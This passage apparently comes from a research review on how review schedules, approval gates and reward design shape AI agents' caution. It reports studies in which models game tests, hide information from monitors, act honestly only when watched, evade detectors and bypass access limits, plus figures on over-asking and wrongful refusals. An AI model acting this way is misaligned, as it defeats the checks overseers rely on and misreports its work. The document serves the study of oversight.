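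Unknown odds can also make a model cautious, even if it isn't very averse to losses. Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion, but Tak and colleagues found that it strongly preferred a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. The four large models in the table above chose the known odds in every answer. A coding agent with this preference might run the release check because the chance of failure is unknown. Grouping ten releases together wouldn't necessarily change that choice, since the odds would still be unknown.

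Laboratory choices only partly predict what retail traders do with real money. Questionnaire answers could predict agents' behavior even less well, because a questionnaire states the gamble explicitly and requires only a choice. In the middle of a long task, a reasoning model that calculates averages correctly might still skip a check because its reasoning covered only how to finish a release, not what could go wrong.

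## Can review frequency matter to an agent that is not loss-averse?

A review schedule can change how boldly an agent should act even if the agent maximises its average payoff, as some reasoning models nearly do. But for such an agent, the schedule matters only if it changes something besides how results are grouped.

### When the schedule makes no difference

Suppose an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over a run, and each reward depends only on what the agent did and how it turned out. One reviewer announces the reward after each step, and another announces only the total at the end. The agent earns the same total from both reviewers whatever it does, so the same behaviour is best under both.

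*RUDDER* (2018), a paper on learning from delayed rewards, proves a general version of this. Suppose two decision problems differ only in their rewards, and every policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) has the same expected total reward in both. Then the same policies are best in both. A developer can therefore move all the reward to the end of a run without changing the best policy, though the agent may take longer to find it.

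Review frequency can matter to an agent that isn't loss-averse if the agent values late rewards less than early ones or can use what the reviews tell it. Suppose a new release method either saves 10 minutes every time or loses 15 minutes every time, with equal probability, and only a reviewer can tell which. Using it for ten releases loses 25 minutes on average. But if the reviewer reports after every release, the agent can drop the method after one failure, and the average becomes a gain of 42.5 minutes. With a report every five releases, the average gain is 12.5 minutes. Frequent reports can therefore make the agent bolder, because it loses less time when an experiment fails.

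### One fault fails the batch

A reviewer often accepts or rejects a batch of work as a whole. For example, a programmer who finds one serious bug in a pull request may send the entire request back. Under this all-or-nothing scoring, a longer batch puts more work at risk.

Suppose a careful step always succeeds and earns 1 point. A bold step earns 1.2 points if it succeeds, which happens 95% of the time, and nothing if it fails. If the reviewer scores each step separately, a bold step is worth 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 on average, so the agent should be bold. If one failure costs the agent the whole batch, ten bold steps are worth

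0.95¹⁰ × 12 ≈ 7.2

while ten careful steps are worth 10. Even one bold step among nine careful ones lowers the average to 9.69. The best choice switches between three steps and four:

| Steps in the batch | All careful | All bold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.18 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.60 |

A bold step adds at most 0.2 points but puts 5% of everything else in the batch at risk. Less frequent review therefore makes this agent more cautious, the opposite of what myopic loss aversion usually predicts.

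However, the stakes have changed along with the schedule. Nine successful bold steps and one failure earn 10.8 points when each step is scored separately, but nothing under all-or-nothing scoring.

The agent's caution also lasts only until a step fails. If its tool results show that the third of ten steps failed, the batch is already worth nothing, and the score gives the agent no reason to be careful with the remaining seven.

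### Catching up with a pass mark

A different rule for scoring batches can reward gambling. Suppose a failed step earns nothing but doesn't cancel the points from other steps, and the reviewer passes a batch of ten steps if it earns at least 10 points. Ten careful steps are certain to pass, so the agent starts carefully.

Now suppose a server fault ruins one of the first five steps, so the agent has 4 points and needs 6 more from the next five steps. Five careful steps would earn only 5 points. Five bold steps would earn 6 if they all succeeded, which happens 77% of the time. The agent should take bold steps even if they succeed only half the time and earn 0.6 points on average, because it would still have a 3% chance of passing, compared with no chance if it worked carefully.

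If the reviewer instead required 1 point from each step, only the ruined step would fail, and the agent would not have to make up for it on other steps. Batching reviews under a pass mark can therefore make an agent reckless once it falls behind.

Training can create the same incentive. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) points out that developers often give a wrong answer and an honest refusal the same low reward, so a model that can't solve a problem loses nothing by guessing. Before the paper's changes, the models tested never refused. The paper proposes scoring a refusal above a wrong answer. Since training can't reinforce a refusal that never happens, the method also rewrites some failed attempts so that they end in a refusal that explains what the model tried.

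### Relying on the reviewer

Suppose a shortcut saves the coding agent 10 minutes but has a 10% chance of causing damage that takes 150 minutes to repair. On average, the shortcut loses 5 minutes (10 − 0.1 × 150 = −5), so the agent avoids it.

Now add an approval gate that stops 60% of the harmful cases before they run and never stops a harmless one. A stopped shortcut saves nothing. Out of 100 shortcuts, 90 save 10 minutes each, the gate stops 6, and 4 go ahead and lose 140 minutes each after subtracting the time saved:

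0.90 × 10 + 0.06 × 0 − 0.04 × 140 = +3.4

The shortcut is now worth taking, and would be with any gate that stopped more than about 36% of the harmful cases.

If this sum leaves nothing out, the agent is right to take the shortcut. But if someone spends an hour investigating each stopped step, that adds an average of 3.6 minutes per shortcut, and each shortcut then loses 0.2 minutes on average. The agent will ignore the investigation time unless its reward includes it, for instance through a penalty of 60 for each stopped step.

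In a related argument, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) says that an agent can guess and fail more often when a system automatically undoes its failed actions, while the developer who benefits from the speed may not pay for the repairs. The paper compares this to the long-debated claim that people with seat belts and better brakes take more risks. It proposes lowering an agent's reputation score whenever the system has to undo its work.

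How often the gate checks a step also matters. If it checks a random share q of steps, and the penalty for a stopped step is P, the shortcut is worth

−5 + q × (8.4 − 0.06P)

| Share of steps checked | No penalty | Penalty of 60 | Penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| 10% | −4.2 | −4.5 | −5.4 |
| 50% | −0.8 | −2.6 | −6.8 |
| 100% | +3.4 | −0.2 | −8.6 |

A penalty of 60 is enough to stop the agent from taking the shortcut at any frequency, but more frequent checks still make the shortcut more tempting. This is because the gate saves the agent a net loss of 140 minutes when it stops a harmful shortcut, so the agent is worse off being stopped than causing the damage only if the penalty is above 140.

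This assumes that the agent's reward includes the damage. If the damage appears only after the run, the agent may be rewarded just for the time it saves. The shortcut is then worth 10 minutes without a gate, and more frequent checks can only make it less attractive. To deter this agent, the penalty would have to exceed about 157 with a check at every step, or about 1,657 with a check at one step in ten. The same gate can therefore make one agent bolder and deter another, depending on whether their rewards include the damage.

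Large penalties also punish good work if the reviewer makes mistakes. With a penalty of 60, a perfectly safe step that saves 10 minutes isn't worth proposing if the reviewer wrongly stops it more than one time in seven.

### Does the agent learn that the gate is there?

An agent can rely on a gate only if it knows about the gate or its training has taken the gate into account. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether training does so depends on the method. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

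The Q-learning method estimates the value of each action from what happens when the agent takes it. If a supervisor replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the result changes only the estimate for the safe action. The estimate for the dangerous action stays as it would be without a supervisor, so the agent keeps proposing that action. Evolution strategies compare the total rewards of slightly different versions of the whole agent, so they favour behaviour that earns more reward with the supervisor present, including ways to get around the supervisor.

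In one experiment, the agent could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring for more reward. Before letting it act in reality, a supervisor ran the agent in a simulation and stopped it if it cheated there. In all 100 training runs, the Q-learning agent cheated in the simulation, so the supervisor stopped it, while the agent trained with evolution strategies behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality.

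The Q-learning agent earned less, but Langlois and Everitt call it arguably preferable because its cheating was obvious. Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In another test, an agent could drink whisky that made its later movements partly random. The Q-learning agent ignored this interference too and drank the whisky, while the agent trained with evolution strategies avoided it.

These experiments used small problems with a few situations and didn't include the methods developers now use to train language models. But those methods also raise the question of which action gets the credit when a gate intervenes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the reward for a proposed action as the reward for whatever the filter lets through. If the agent proposes a dangerous action and the filter substitutes a useful one, the dangerous proposal gets the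 full reward for the useful one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent trained this way may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it.

A penalty for each intervention gives the agent a reason to stop proposing actions that trigger one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes earlier work in which a person cancelled dangerous actions and the agent lost reward each time, so it gradually learned to avoid them. According to the survey, a badly designed filter can also make an agent too conservative, because the agent never experiences some of the situations the filter rules out.

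### Reward for each step or for the final result

Developers train language models by having them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If shortcuts score higher, the agent can learn to take them without calculating whether they are worthwhile.

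If only the final result is rewarded, the reward doesn't show which actions deserve the credit. *TRACE* (2026) notes that outcome-only training gives every action in a run the same credit. If the coding agent skips a release check and the run succeeds anyway, training reinforces the skipped check along with the good work. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) similarly points out that two runs with the same result get the same reward even if one is full of failed tool calls, so it adds a reward for valid calls.

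Final rewards are also rare on long tasks. Suppose an agent must get twenty steps in a row right to succeed, and has an 80% chance of getting each one right. It succeeds in 1.2% of its runs, and 83% of groups of sixteen attempts contain no success at all. All the attempts in such a group score the same, so they give GRPO no training signal.

Rewarding each step gives an agent more to learn from and can encourage exploration by rewarding partial progress. But the agent may learn to earn the step rewards instead of finishing the task. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found this when they trained models to solve mathematics problems, with a second model scoring each step. When training added up the scores, the models learned to write steps that only discussed the problem. These steps scored well because they contained no errors, while attempts at a solution risked a low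 score. The models stopped solving problems, and training collapsed almost immediately.

Scoring each answer by its worst step fixed this, because adding introductory steps no longer raised the score. The models then reached results comparable to those from training on final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. The best model was trained with the step scores plus checks of the final answer for a tenth of the problems. Combining the scores differently changed whether the models avoided the difficult part of the task, even though the step-by-step reviews stayed the same.

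This worst-step rule resembles all-or-nothing scoring. It could encourage an agent to take fewer steps, since an extra step can lower the minimum score but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues saw some models learn to answer in one step or none, and adjusted how training compared answers of different lengths to prevent this.

*TRACE* keeps the check of the final result but also rewards each tool call according to how much it changes the estimated chance of success. These changes add up to the difference between the last estimate and the first, so in principle such rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, as in *RUDDER*. Many other step rewards don't have this property, and *RSPO* (2026) warns that they can conflict with the final result. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports good results from using automatic checks where they are reliable and a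 model's judgement elsewhere.

### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Even when every step is reviewed, training can reward an early action for what it makes possible later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for preventing this when an agent might cheat over several steps in ways that no reviewer would notice. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" here means that later rewards don't affect what the agent learns about an earlier action, which has nothing to do with loss aversion.

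Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, ordinary training chooses the action at step t to maximise

r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

while MONA maximises only

r_t^I + r_t^A

Here r_t^I is the immediate reward and r_t^A is the reviewer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look useful to the reviewer.

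Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Reviewers rewarded tests for being correct but didn't check whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it scored lower during training but wrote better code according to separate tests.

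- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide. Nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model made the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality.

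- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the task. By blocking the camera with one box, it could push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned further ahead learned to do this.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the published data from a neural-network version of the box task. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training, but with MONA it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

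In the two language-model settings, both methods used the same step rewards, so reviewing every step was not enough to prevent cheating. The important difference was how many later rewards could influence each action, which depends on the training method and not on the review schedule.

The reviewer also had to judge each action without relying on its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model completed the task, the loan model learned to pass nationality to the copy and cheated again. Prat advised against judging actions without their results because people would do whatever the boss expected. MONA deliberately trains the agent to do what the reviewer expects, because the alternative may be a plan that the reviewer can't understand.

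As a result, MONA agents may miss good ideas that look wrong to the reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players but was brilliant. They expected MONA to earn less measured reward almost by definition, and in January 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the reviewer to evaluate accurately.

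MONA also depends on the reviewer approving good actions. Heath replaced the perfect reviewer in the box task with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that can't do the task has little chance to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show that imperfect reviewers make agents cautious.

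### Can harsher penalties replace frequent checks?

In theory, a developer could review less often during training and more severely punish what the reviews catch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested a version of this with models that wrote programs. The models could pass a weak automatic check by supplying their own fake tests, and did so in about a quarter of attempts at the start. A stronger check could catch this but examined only some of the attempts that passed the weak one. An attempt that passed scored 3.5, and an ordinary failure scored 0.5.

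| Passing attempts checked | Which groups come first | Score if caught | Cheating late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 53% |
| One third | Random | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| One third | Fewest passes | −2.5 | Near 0% |
| One fifth | Fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.1–0.3% |
| One tenth | Fewest passes | −2.5 | 40–45% |
| One tenth | Fewest passes | −11.5 | 10%, then 45% with more training |

A bigger penalty made up for rare checks only temporarily. Choosing what to check worked better. Under GRPO, cheating gains most when few other attempts at the same problem pass. In a group of sixteen attempts, training reinforces an undetected cheat 15 times more strongly when it is the only pass than when it is one of fifteen.

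The score for a caught attempt also mattered. When Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes each time and scored caught attempts as ordinary failures, cheating remained at 46%. With a score of −2.5, checking the same number of groups almost eliminated cheating. If every passing attempt in a group is a cheat and scores the same as a failure, the model learns nothing from the group. A lower score for cheats pushes the model away from cheating.

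Li and colleagues also proved a result that resembles the baseline for review schedules. If training only subtracts the group's average score, checking attempts individually or in whole groups has the same average effect on learning, though the amount of noise can differ. This holds provided each attempt is equally likely to be checked and the penalties are the same. It fails when training also rescales scores by how much they vary within a group, as training did in the programming experiment. The result also applies to separate attempts, not successive steps in one run.

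In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) likewise found that checking only some responses could reduce cheating and improve correctness if the correction outweighed the reward for cheating. They also proved that no method can guarantee these improvements using only the weak check, because its records look the same whether an accepted answer is right or wrong.

Penalties can also teach a model to hide its cheating. In *hacktrace* (2026), strong penalties suppressed cheating while weak ones didn't. But when the penalty came from a detector based on word frequencies, the model learned to write cheating programs with few comments. The detector then missed almost all of them, and cheating returned to 46% of passing attempts. A low rate of rejected actions could mean that an agent has become more careful or that it has learned to evade its reviewer.

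### When caution becomes too many questions

A reviewer can also train an agent to ask before acting. *PACT* (2026), which studies robots that help people with household tasks, uses this reward, where c is the cost of a question:

| | Question needed | Question unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Robot doesn't ask | −1 | 1 |

If the robot thinks there is a probability p that it needs to ask, and asking reduces its reward by c, then asking is worth p − c and not asking is worth 1 − 2p, so it should ask when p is greater than (1 + c)/3. When c is 0.1, this threshold is about 37%. If the penalty for failing to ask were 10 instead of 1, the robot should ask whenever p exceeded about 9%, and most of its questions could be unnecessary.

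Penalising questions too heavily can make an agent ask too few. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong early penalties for using tools can stop a model from exploring them during training, so it learns to avoid tools altogether. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewards each question an agent asks a person according to whether it was useful, and includes a condition that stops the agent from doing well by never asking. Training with this reward made agents more likely to ask when they needed to and less likely to ask when they didn't. Agents trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, so better rewards may teach a fairly general skill.

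Models can still ask for approval too often. In *DelegationBench* (2026), they made the right decision 99.7% of the time when the rules required them to ask, but only 73.5% of the time when the rules allowed them to act. Some models asked again after receiving approval. The gap between the two rates didn't appear in every kind of task, and the test can't show whether training penalties caused it.

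### A schedule the agent meets only after training

Once developers deploy an agent, its weights usually stay fixed, so rejections no longer train it to be cautious. The review schedule can then affect its choices only through what the agent knows about the schedule or sees during the run, although the agent may keep habits it learned under an earlier schedule.

Those habits can be wrong for the new schedule. In the earlier example, the shortcut saved 3.4 minutes when there was a gate. An agent that learned to take it in training and then worked without a gate would lose 5 minutes on average each time. An agent trained with large penalties might instead keep asking for approval when mistakes were easy to undo. Developers who test an agent under a new schedule need to know which schedule it trained under, because two agents could respond differently to identical reviews.

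Refusals during a run can also change behaviour without changing the weights. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) put examples of a model refusing requests into that model's context, then gave it ordinary tasks. After twenty refusals, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 14.8% of the tasks, up from none at the start. The rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B rose only to 0.8%. In these examples the model refused a user, but an agent may react differently when a reviewer refuses one of its actions.

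## What happens when AI agents are checked more or less often?

Researchers have paused coding agents every few steps to give them advice, questioned agents while they worked, and warned agents that someone would review their actions. Oversight changed the agents' behaviour in most of these experiments, but none switched only the review schedule, from per-step to batched, and counted how many risky actions the agents chose.

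### Checks every three steps or every fifteen

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied the frequency of checks most directly in *Cadence*. They had a coding agent built on GPT-5-mini try to fix 300 real bugs from open-source Python projects. They set the agent to pause every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps while a second model, GPT-5.2, read its recent steps and gave it advice. A fix counted as a success if it passed the tests for that bug and didn't break anything that had worked before.

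In an earlier run without a monitor, the agent had solved 145 of the bugs and failed on 155. With a check every three steps, it solved 37 of the 155 bugs it had failed on (23.87%), compared with 22 (14.19%) with a check every fifteen steps. It solved at least 88.28% of the other 145 at every interval. Wang and colleagues conclude that struggling agents need frequent checks, while agents that are doing well can manage with fewer.

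Grouping the bugs by an earlier result complicates this. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It solves about 50 on its first run. If it tries all 100 again without a monitor, it will solve about 25 of the tasks it failed and about 25 of the tasks it solved. Its success rate seems to have risen from 0% to 50% on the first group and fallen from 100% to 50% on the second, although the agent hasn't changed. Without a second unmonitored run, we can't tell how many of the 22 to 37 rescued bugs the agent would have solved anyway.

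The comparison between intervals is more reliable because it uses the same bugs at every interval. But the 145 solved bugs left almost no room for improvement, so frequent checks couldn't have helped much with them. A developer also doesn't know which group a new bug belongs to.

The main experiment avoids this problem by reporting success on all 300 bugs. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash in two different agent programs:

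| Advice from the monitor | mini-swe-agent | Moatless |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.0% | 24.0% |
| Every 3 steps | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| Every 5 steps | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Every 7 steps | 26.3% | 31.0% |

Having a monitor helped at every interval, but changing the interval made a clear difference only for mini-swe-agent, and only between checks every five steps and every seven. The interval mattered more when the monitor could also discard a bad step before it ran and make the agent propose another. With that monitor, mini-swe-agent solved 45.7% of the bugs when checked every three steps, 42.0% every five and 33.3% every seven.

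Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive schedule. The first check comes after five steps, and the interval grows by two steps after each check that finds nothing serious and returns to five when the monitor discards a step. With this schedule, the agent solved 42.3% of the bugs with an average of 5.9 checks per bug, compared with 33.3% and 5.1 checks when it was checked every seven steps. Checking every three steps led to a slightly higher success rate than the adaptive schedule, but the difference could be due to chance, and it took more than twice as many checks.

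None of these figures measures caution. An agent that fixes more bugs when checked often may be taking fewer risks, or taking the same risks and being corrected more. Another model also gave advice at each check, so agents that were checked more often got more help as well as more oversight.

### More interventions or better ones

The quality of the advice can matter more than the amount. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained a small model called HiSentinel to look at every action a coding agent proposes. HiSentinel allows the action, sends it back with advice, or pauses the agent until a person answers a question. They compared it with two monitors built on the same small model but without the special training. One looked at every action, and the other, SWE-PRM, gave feedback every five steps. The agent, Qwen3-Coder, attempted 50 bugs:

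| Monitor | Interventions | Judged beneficial | Bugs gained | Bugs lost | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | – | 15 |
| Untrained, looks at every action | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| SWE-PRM, every five steps | 284 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| HiSentinel, looks at every action | 242 | 109 | 8 | 1 | 22 |

SWE-PRM intervened more often than HiSentinel, but the agent solved fewer bugs with it than with no monitor. With only 50 bugs, SWE-PRM's one gain and six losses could easily be chance, while HiSentinel's eight gains and one loss are harder to explain that way (p ≈ 0.04 on a simple paired test). The special training probably explains much of HiSentinel's advantage, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether checking every step is better than checking every fifth.

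HiSentinel reviewed every action but intervened only about five times per bug, so an agent can be reviewed at every step and still work mostly undisturbed. Like Wang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues measured how often agents succeeded, not how cautiously they acted.

An analysis of 1,184 failed runs suggests why long gaps between checks can be harmful. Half of the agents had made their decisive mistake by step 7, and the runs became unrecoverable around step 12, but the first visible failure appeared only around step 16. A monitor that first checks at step 15 may therefore be too late to save the run.

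### Questions during the run

Interrupting an agent often and giving it useful information are hard to separate, but one experiment comes close. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Monitoring*, had agents built on five different models do office tasks such as sending emails and managing accounts. In some runs, the researchers also assigned the agent a harmful side task, such as leaking a password-like key. A monitor could ask the agent questions but couldn't approve or block anything. In all four of these conditions, the agent knew from the start that a monitor might question it:

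| Questions the agent received | Runs in which it completed the harmful task |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Frequent stock questions | 44.4% |
| Specific questions, only when something looked unclear or worrying | 29.3% |
| Frequent specific questions | 20.7% |

The stock questions came from a fixed list and were unrelated to what the agent had just done, so they are the closest these experiments come to testing frequency alone. Their estimated effect was near zero, but the results are consistent with anything from a 7-point reduction to a 17-point increase.

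Monitors that asked more questions didn't reliably have a larger effect. GPT-4.1-mini asked more questions as a monitor than Claude Opus 4.7 did, but reduced harmful behaviour less. However, when Shan and colleagues restarted runs from the same first question, agents completed the harmful task less often if the monitor kept asking questions (21.3%) than if it stopped (44.0%).

In runs without a harmful task, frequent specific questions also lowered success on the user's task by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the monitor. Questions asked only when something seemed unclear or worrying lowered it by at most about 3 points.

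This evidence is about whether an agent carries out a harmful instruction, not how willing it is to take risks. An agent asked a pointed question learns that somebody has noticed a particular action, and may treat that as a new instruction from the people it works for. In 28–31% of the runs where the agent was questioned, it disclosed the side task in its first answer. An experiment on review schedules could still use the stock questions. If the reviewer told the agent only that its last five steps had been reviewed, a change in its behaviour couldn't come from better advice.

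### Telling an agent that somebody will look

A schedule can also affect an agent before the first review, if the agent knows about it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested how much a single sentence about oversight can do. He gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The model could fail honestly or cheat by writing a special case for that test. Each condition added one sentence to the instructions for the same 60 tasks:

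| Added sentence | Tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work afterwards | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases to pass tests | 1 |

These effects are large, and the model still solved nearly all of the ordinary tasks. When Ghosh repeated two of the conditions side by side, the model cheated on 24 tasks when given no notice and on 6 when told that the session was recorded.

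But the most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, so the notices may have worked by reminding the model that special cases count as cheating rather than by making it expect to be caught. Two other Claude models rarely cheated even without the notices, so the experiment provides little evidence about how notices affect them.

Cheating reflects boldness more closely than the success rates in the bug-fixing experiments do, because the model chose a shortcut when an honest alternative was available and before any reviewer had approved or blocked anything. However, the experiment compared an announced review with no announcement and didn't vary how often reviews would happen. A follow-up could vary this by telling the model that a reviewer reads either one session in ten or every session.

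Across the three models, half of the 55 cheats that Ghosh analysed had happened by the model's fourth turn, and in 16 the model wrote the special case before running any test. Batched review with a first check after the fifth step would have come too late to discourage most of them. For shortcuts like these, a review schedule can influence the agent's first choice only if the agent knows about the schedule in advance.

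### Logging, revision and veto

Reviews that happen equally often can still differ in what the reviewer is allowed to do. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had language models set prices for two competing sellers over many rounds. Without oversight, such agents tend to drift towards higher prices than competition would normally allow. The researchers compared three kinds of oversight: recording the prices, asking an agent to revise its price once, and vetoing the price.

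The most effective kind of oversight depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, while requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. In a regression, vetoes lowered an index of overpricing by 0.89 and requests for revision lowered it by 0.46, but these figures obscure the exception of GPT-5.4 mini, which kept its prices too high under all three kinds of oversight.

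A lower price is also not clearly a more cautious choice, since a seller can lose money by charging too little. Still, the experiment points to a problem that could affect tests of review schedules. If a schedule made one model bolder and another more timid, testing only one model would be misleading, and averaging the results of both might show no effect.

### When the agent's own report decides what gets checked

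Reviewers who can't check everything may concentrate on whatever the agent says is important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed how this can discourage honest reports. A model answers a question and then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each piece of information affected its answer. To check a score, the researchers change that piece of information three times and count how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the model's score and the share of those three tests in which the answer changed.

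Suppose changing one fact alters the answer half the time. The honest score is 0.5, but three trials can never come out at exactly one half, so even an honest model pays an average penalty of

0.5 × 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.08

If the researchers check facts in proportion to their reported importance, a model that reports an importance of 0 avoids the check and loses nothing. If they check facts regardless of the report, the model loses 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33 whenever they check a fact it reported as 0, so honesty is better.

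A simulated agent that maximised its score reported 37% of the influential facts as unimportant under the first rule, and reported every fact honestly under the second. It reported honestly about 98% of the time when the researchers reserved 10% of their checks for facts chosen regardless of what the agent reported.

Zhang and colleagues then gave five real language models a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed the expected payoff of each report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest payoff under the current rule. When they had only a description of the rule, they adapted much less. A developer who changes how an agent's work is checked therefore can't assume the agent will work out what the new rule rewards.

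This experiment measured honesty about explanations, not caution. But many agents decide when to ask for approval, so the same incentive could arise if they face extra scrutiny only when they ask.

### After a refusal

When a reviewer refuses an action, the agent can stop, ask the user, or try something else. In OpenAI's snapshot of its automated reviewer, the agent either asked the user or found a safer route after every refusal.

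"Trying something else" can be cautious or bold. Suppose a reviewer won't let the coding agent release a program with the check switched off. The agent has become more careful if it then investigates why the check failed, but it is still taking the same risk if it looks for another way to publish the program unchecked. An experiment has to record what the agent tries next, because counting refusals or completed tasks wouldn't distinguish these two responses.

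Agents do sometimes take the bolder course and get around a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents it describes into four categories, two of which involve this behavior. In one, Claude reached data that a website had restricted to people who had a token or paid a fee. In the other, it got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic reports that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

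The limits in these cases were technical barriers. An agent may see a barrier as a problem to solve, whereas a reviewer can explain why an action is wrong. Anthropic also selected the cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often Claude stops when it meets a limit.

Coding agents usually respond to a refusal that comes with an explanation. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent put a fix in the wrong one of two places in the code. The monitor discarded the submission and explained the mistake, and the agent moved the fix and solved the bug. The researchers examined 284 failed runs and attributed only 8 to the agent ignoring good advice. In another 112, the agent accepted the advice but strayed from it while carrying it out.

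The agent solved the most bugs, 42.3%, when the monitor could choose between sending back a step and only giving advice. It solved 38.0% when the monitor sent back the step at every check, and 35.0% when the monitor could only advise. Zhao and colleagues also tested versions of HiSentinel that raised fewer false alarms but missed more real mistakes. With these versions, the agent solved 34% or 36% of the bugs instead of 44%. They suggest that an agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, while a missed mistake goes ahead.

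A reviewer can also end the run. Shan and colleagues studied runs where the agent had a harmful task as well as the user's task. They found that a monitor that could stop the agent reduced success on the user's task by 13.5 percentage points more than frequent questions did. The monitor also prevented somewhat more harm, but that difference could be due to chance.

### When other agents share the responsibility

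An agent may also be less careful when others could catch a problem too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on tasks where safety conflicts with cost. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal.

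The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody can do both. The 100 test patients include 28 with sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27 people, and even if it makes no unnecessary treatments, the average cost is

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore have to choose between saving lives and saving money, and the share of sepsis cases their program catches shows which they favored. This share comes closer to measuring caution than anything in the bug-fixing experiments, because the safer choice costs a known amount of money.

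With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. The gap didn't always grow with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task.

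Teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility and conclude that it accounts for much of the gap. So a team's lower score reflects both what its agents failed to find out and which risks they were willing to take.

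On the sepsis task, none of the six review setups the researchers tried reliably made teams as careful as a single agent. In each setup, a coder couldn't finish its part of the program until a reviewer approved it. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everyone, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

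Making one agent responsible for safety worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, a coder who had to make sure the whole system was safe and could change any part of it. Appointing a safety lead alone was the next most reliable, while the specification alone helped only modestly and inconsistently.

The experiment compared teams with and without approval gates but didn't vary how much work each gate covered. The reviewers were other agents on the team, so a person who approves each command might have a different effect. Still, an agent that works alone under per-step review also shares responsibility with its reviewer, so it could become less careful for the same reason the teams did, even without estimating how many mistakes the reviewer will catch.

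## How does the frequency of review affect the reviewer?

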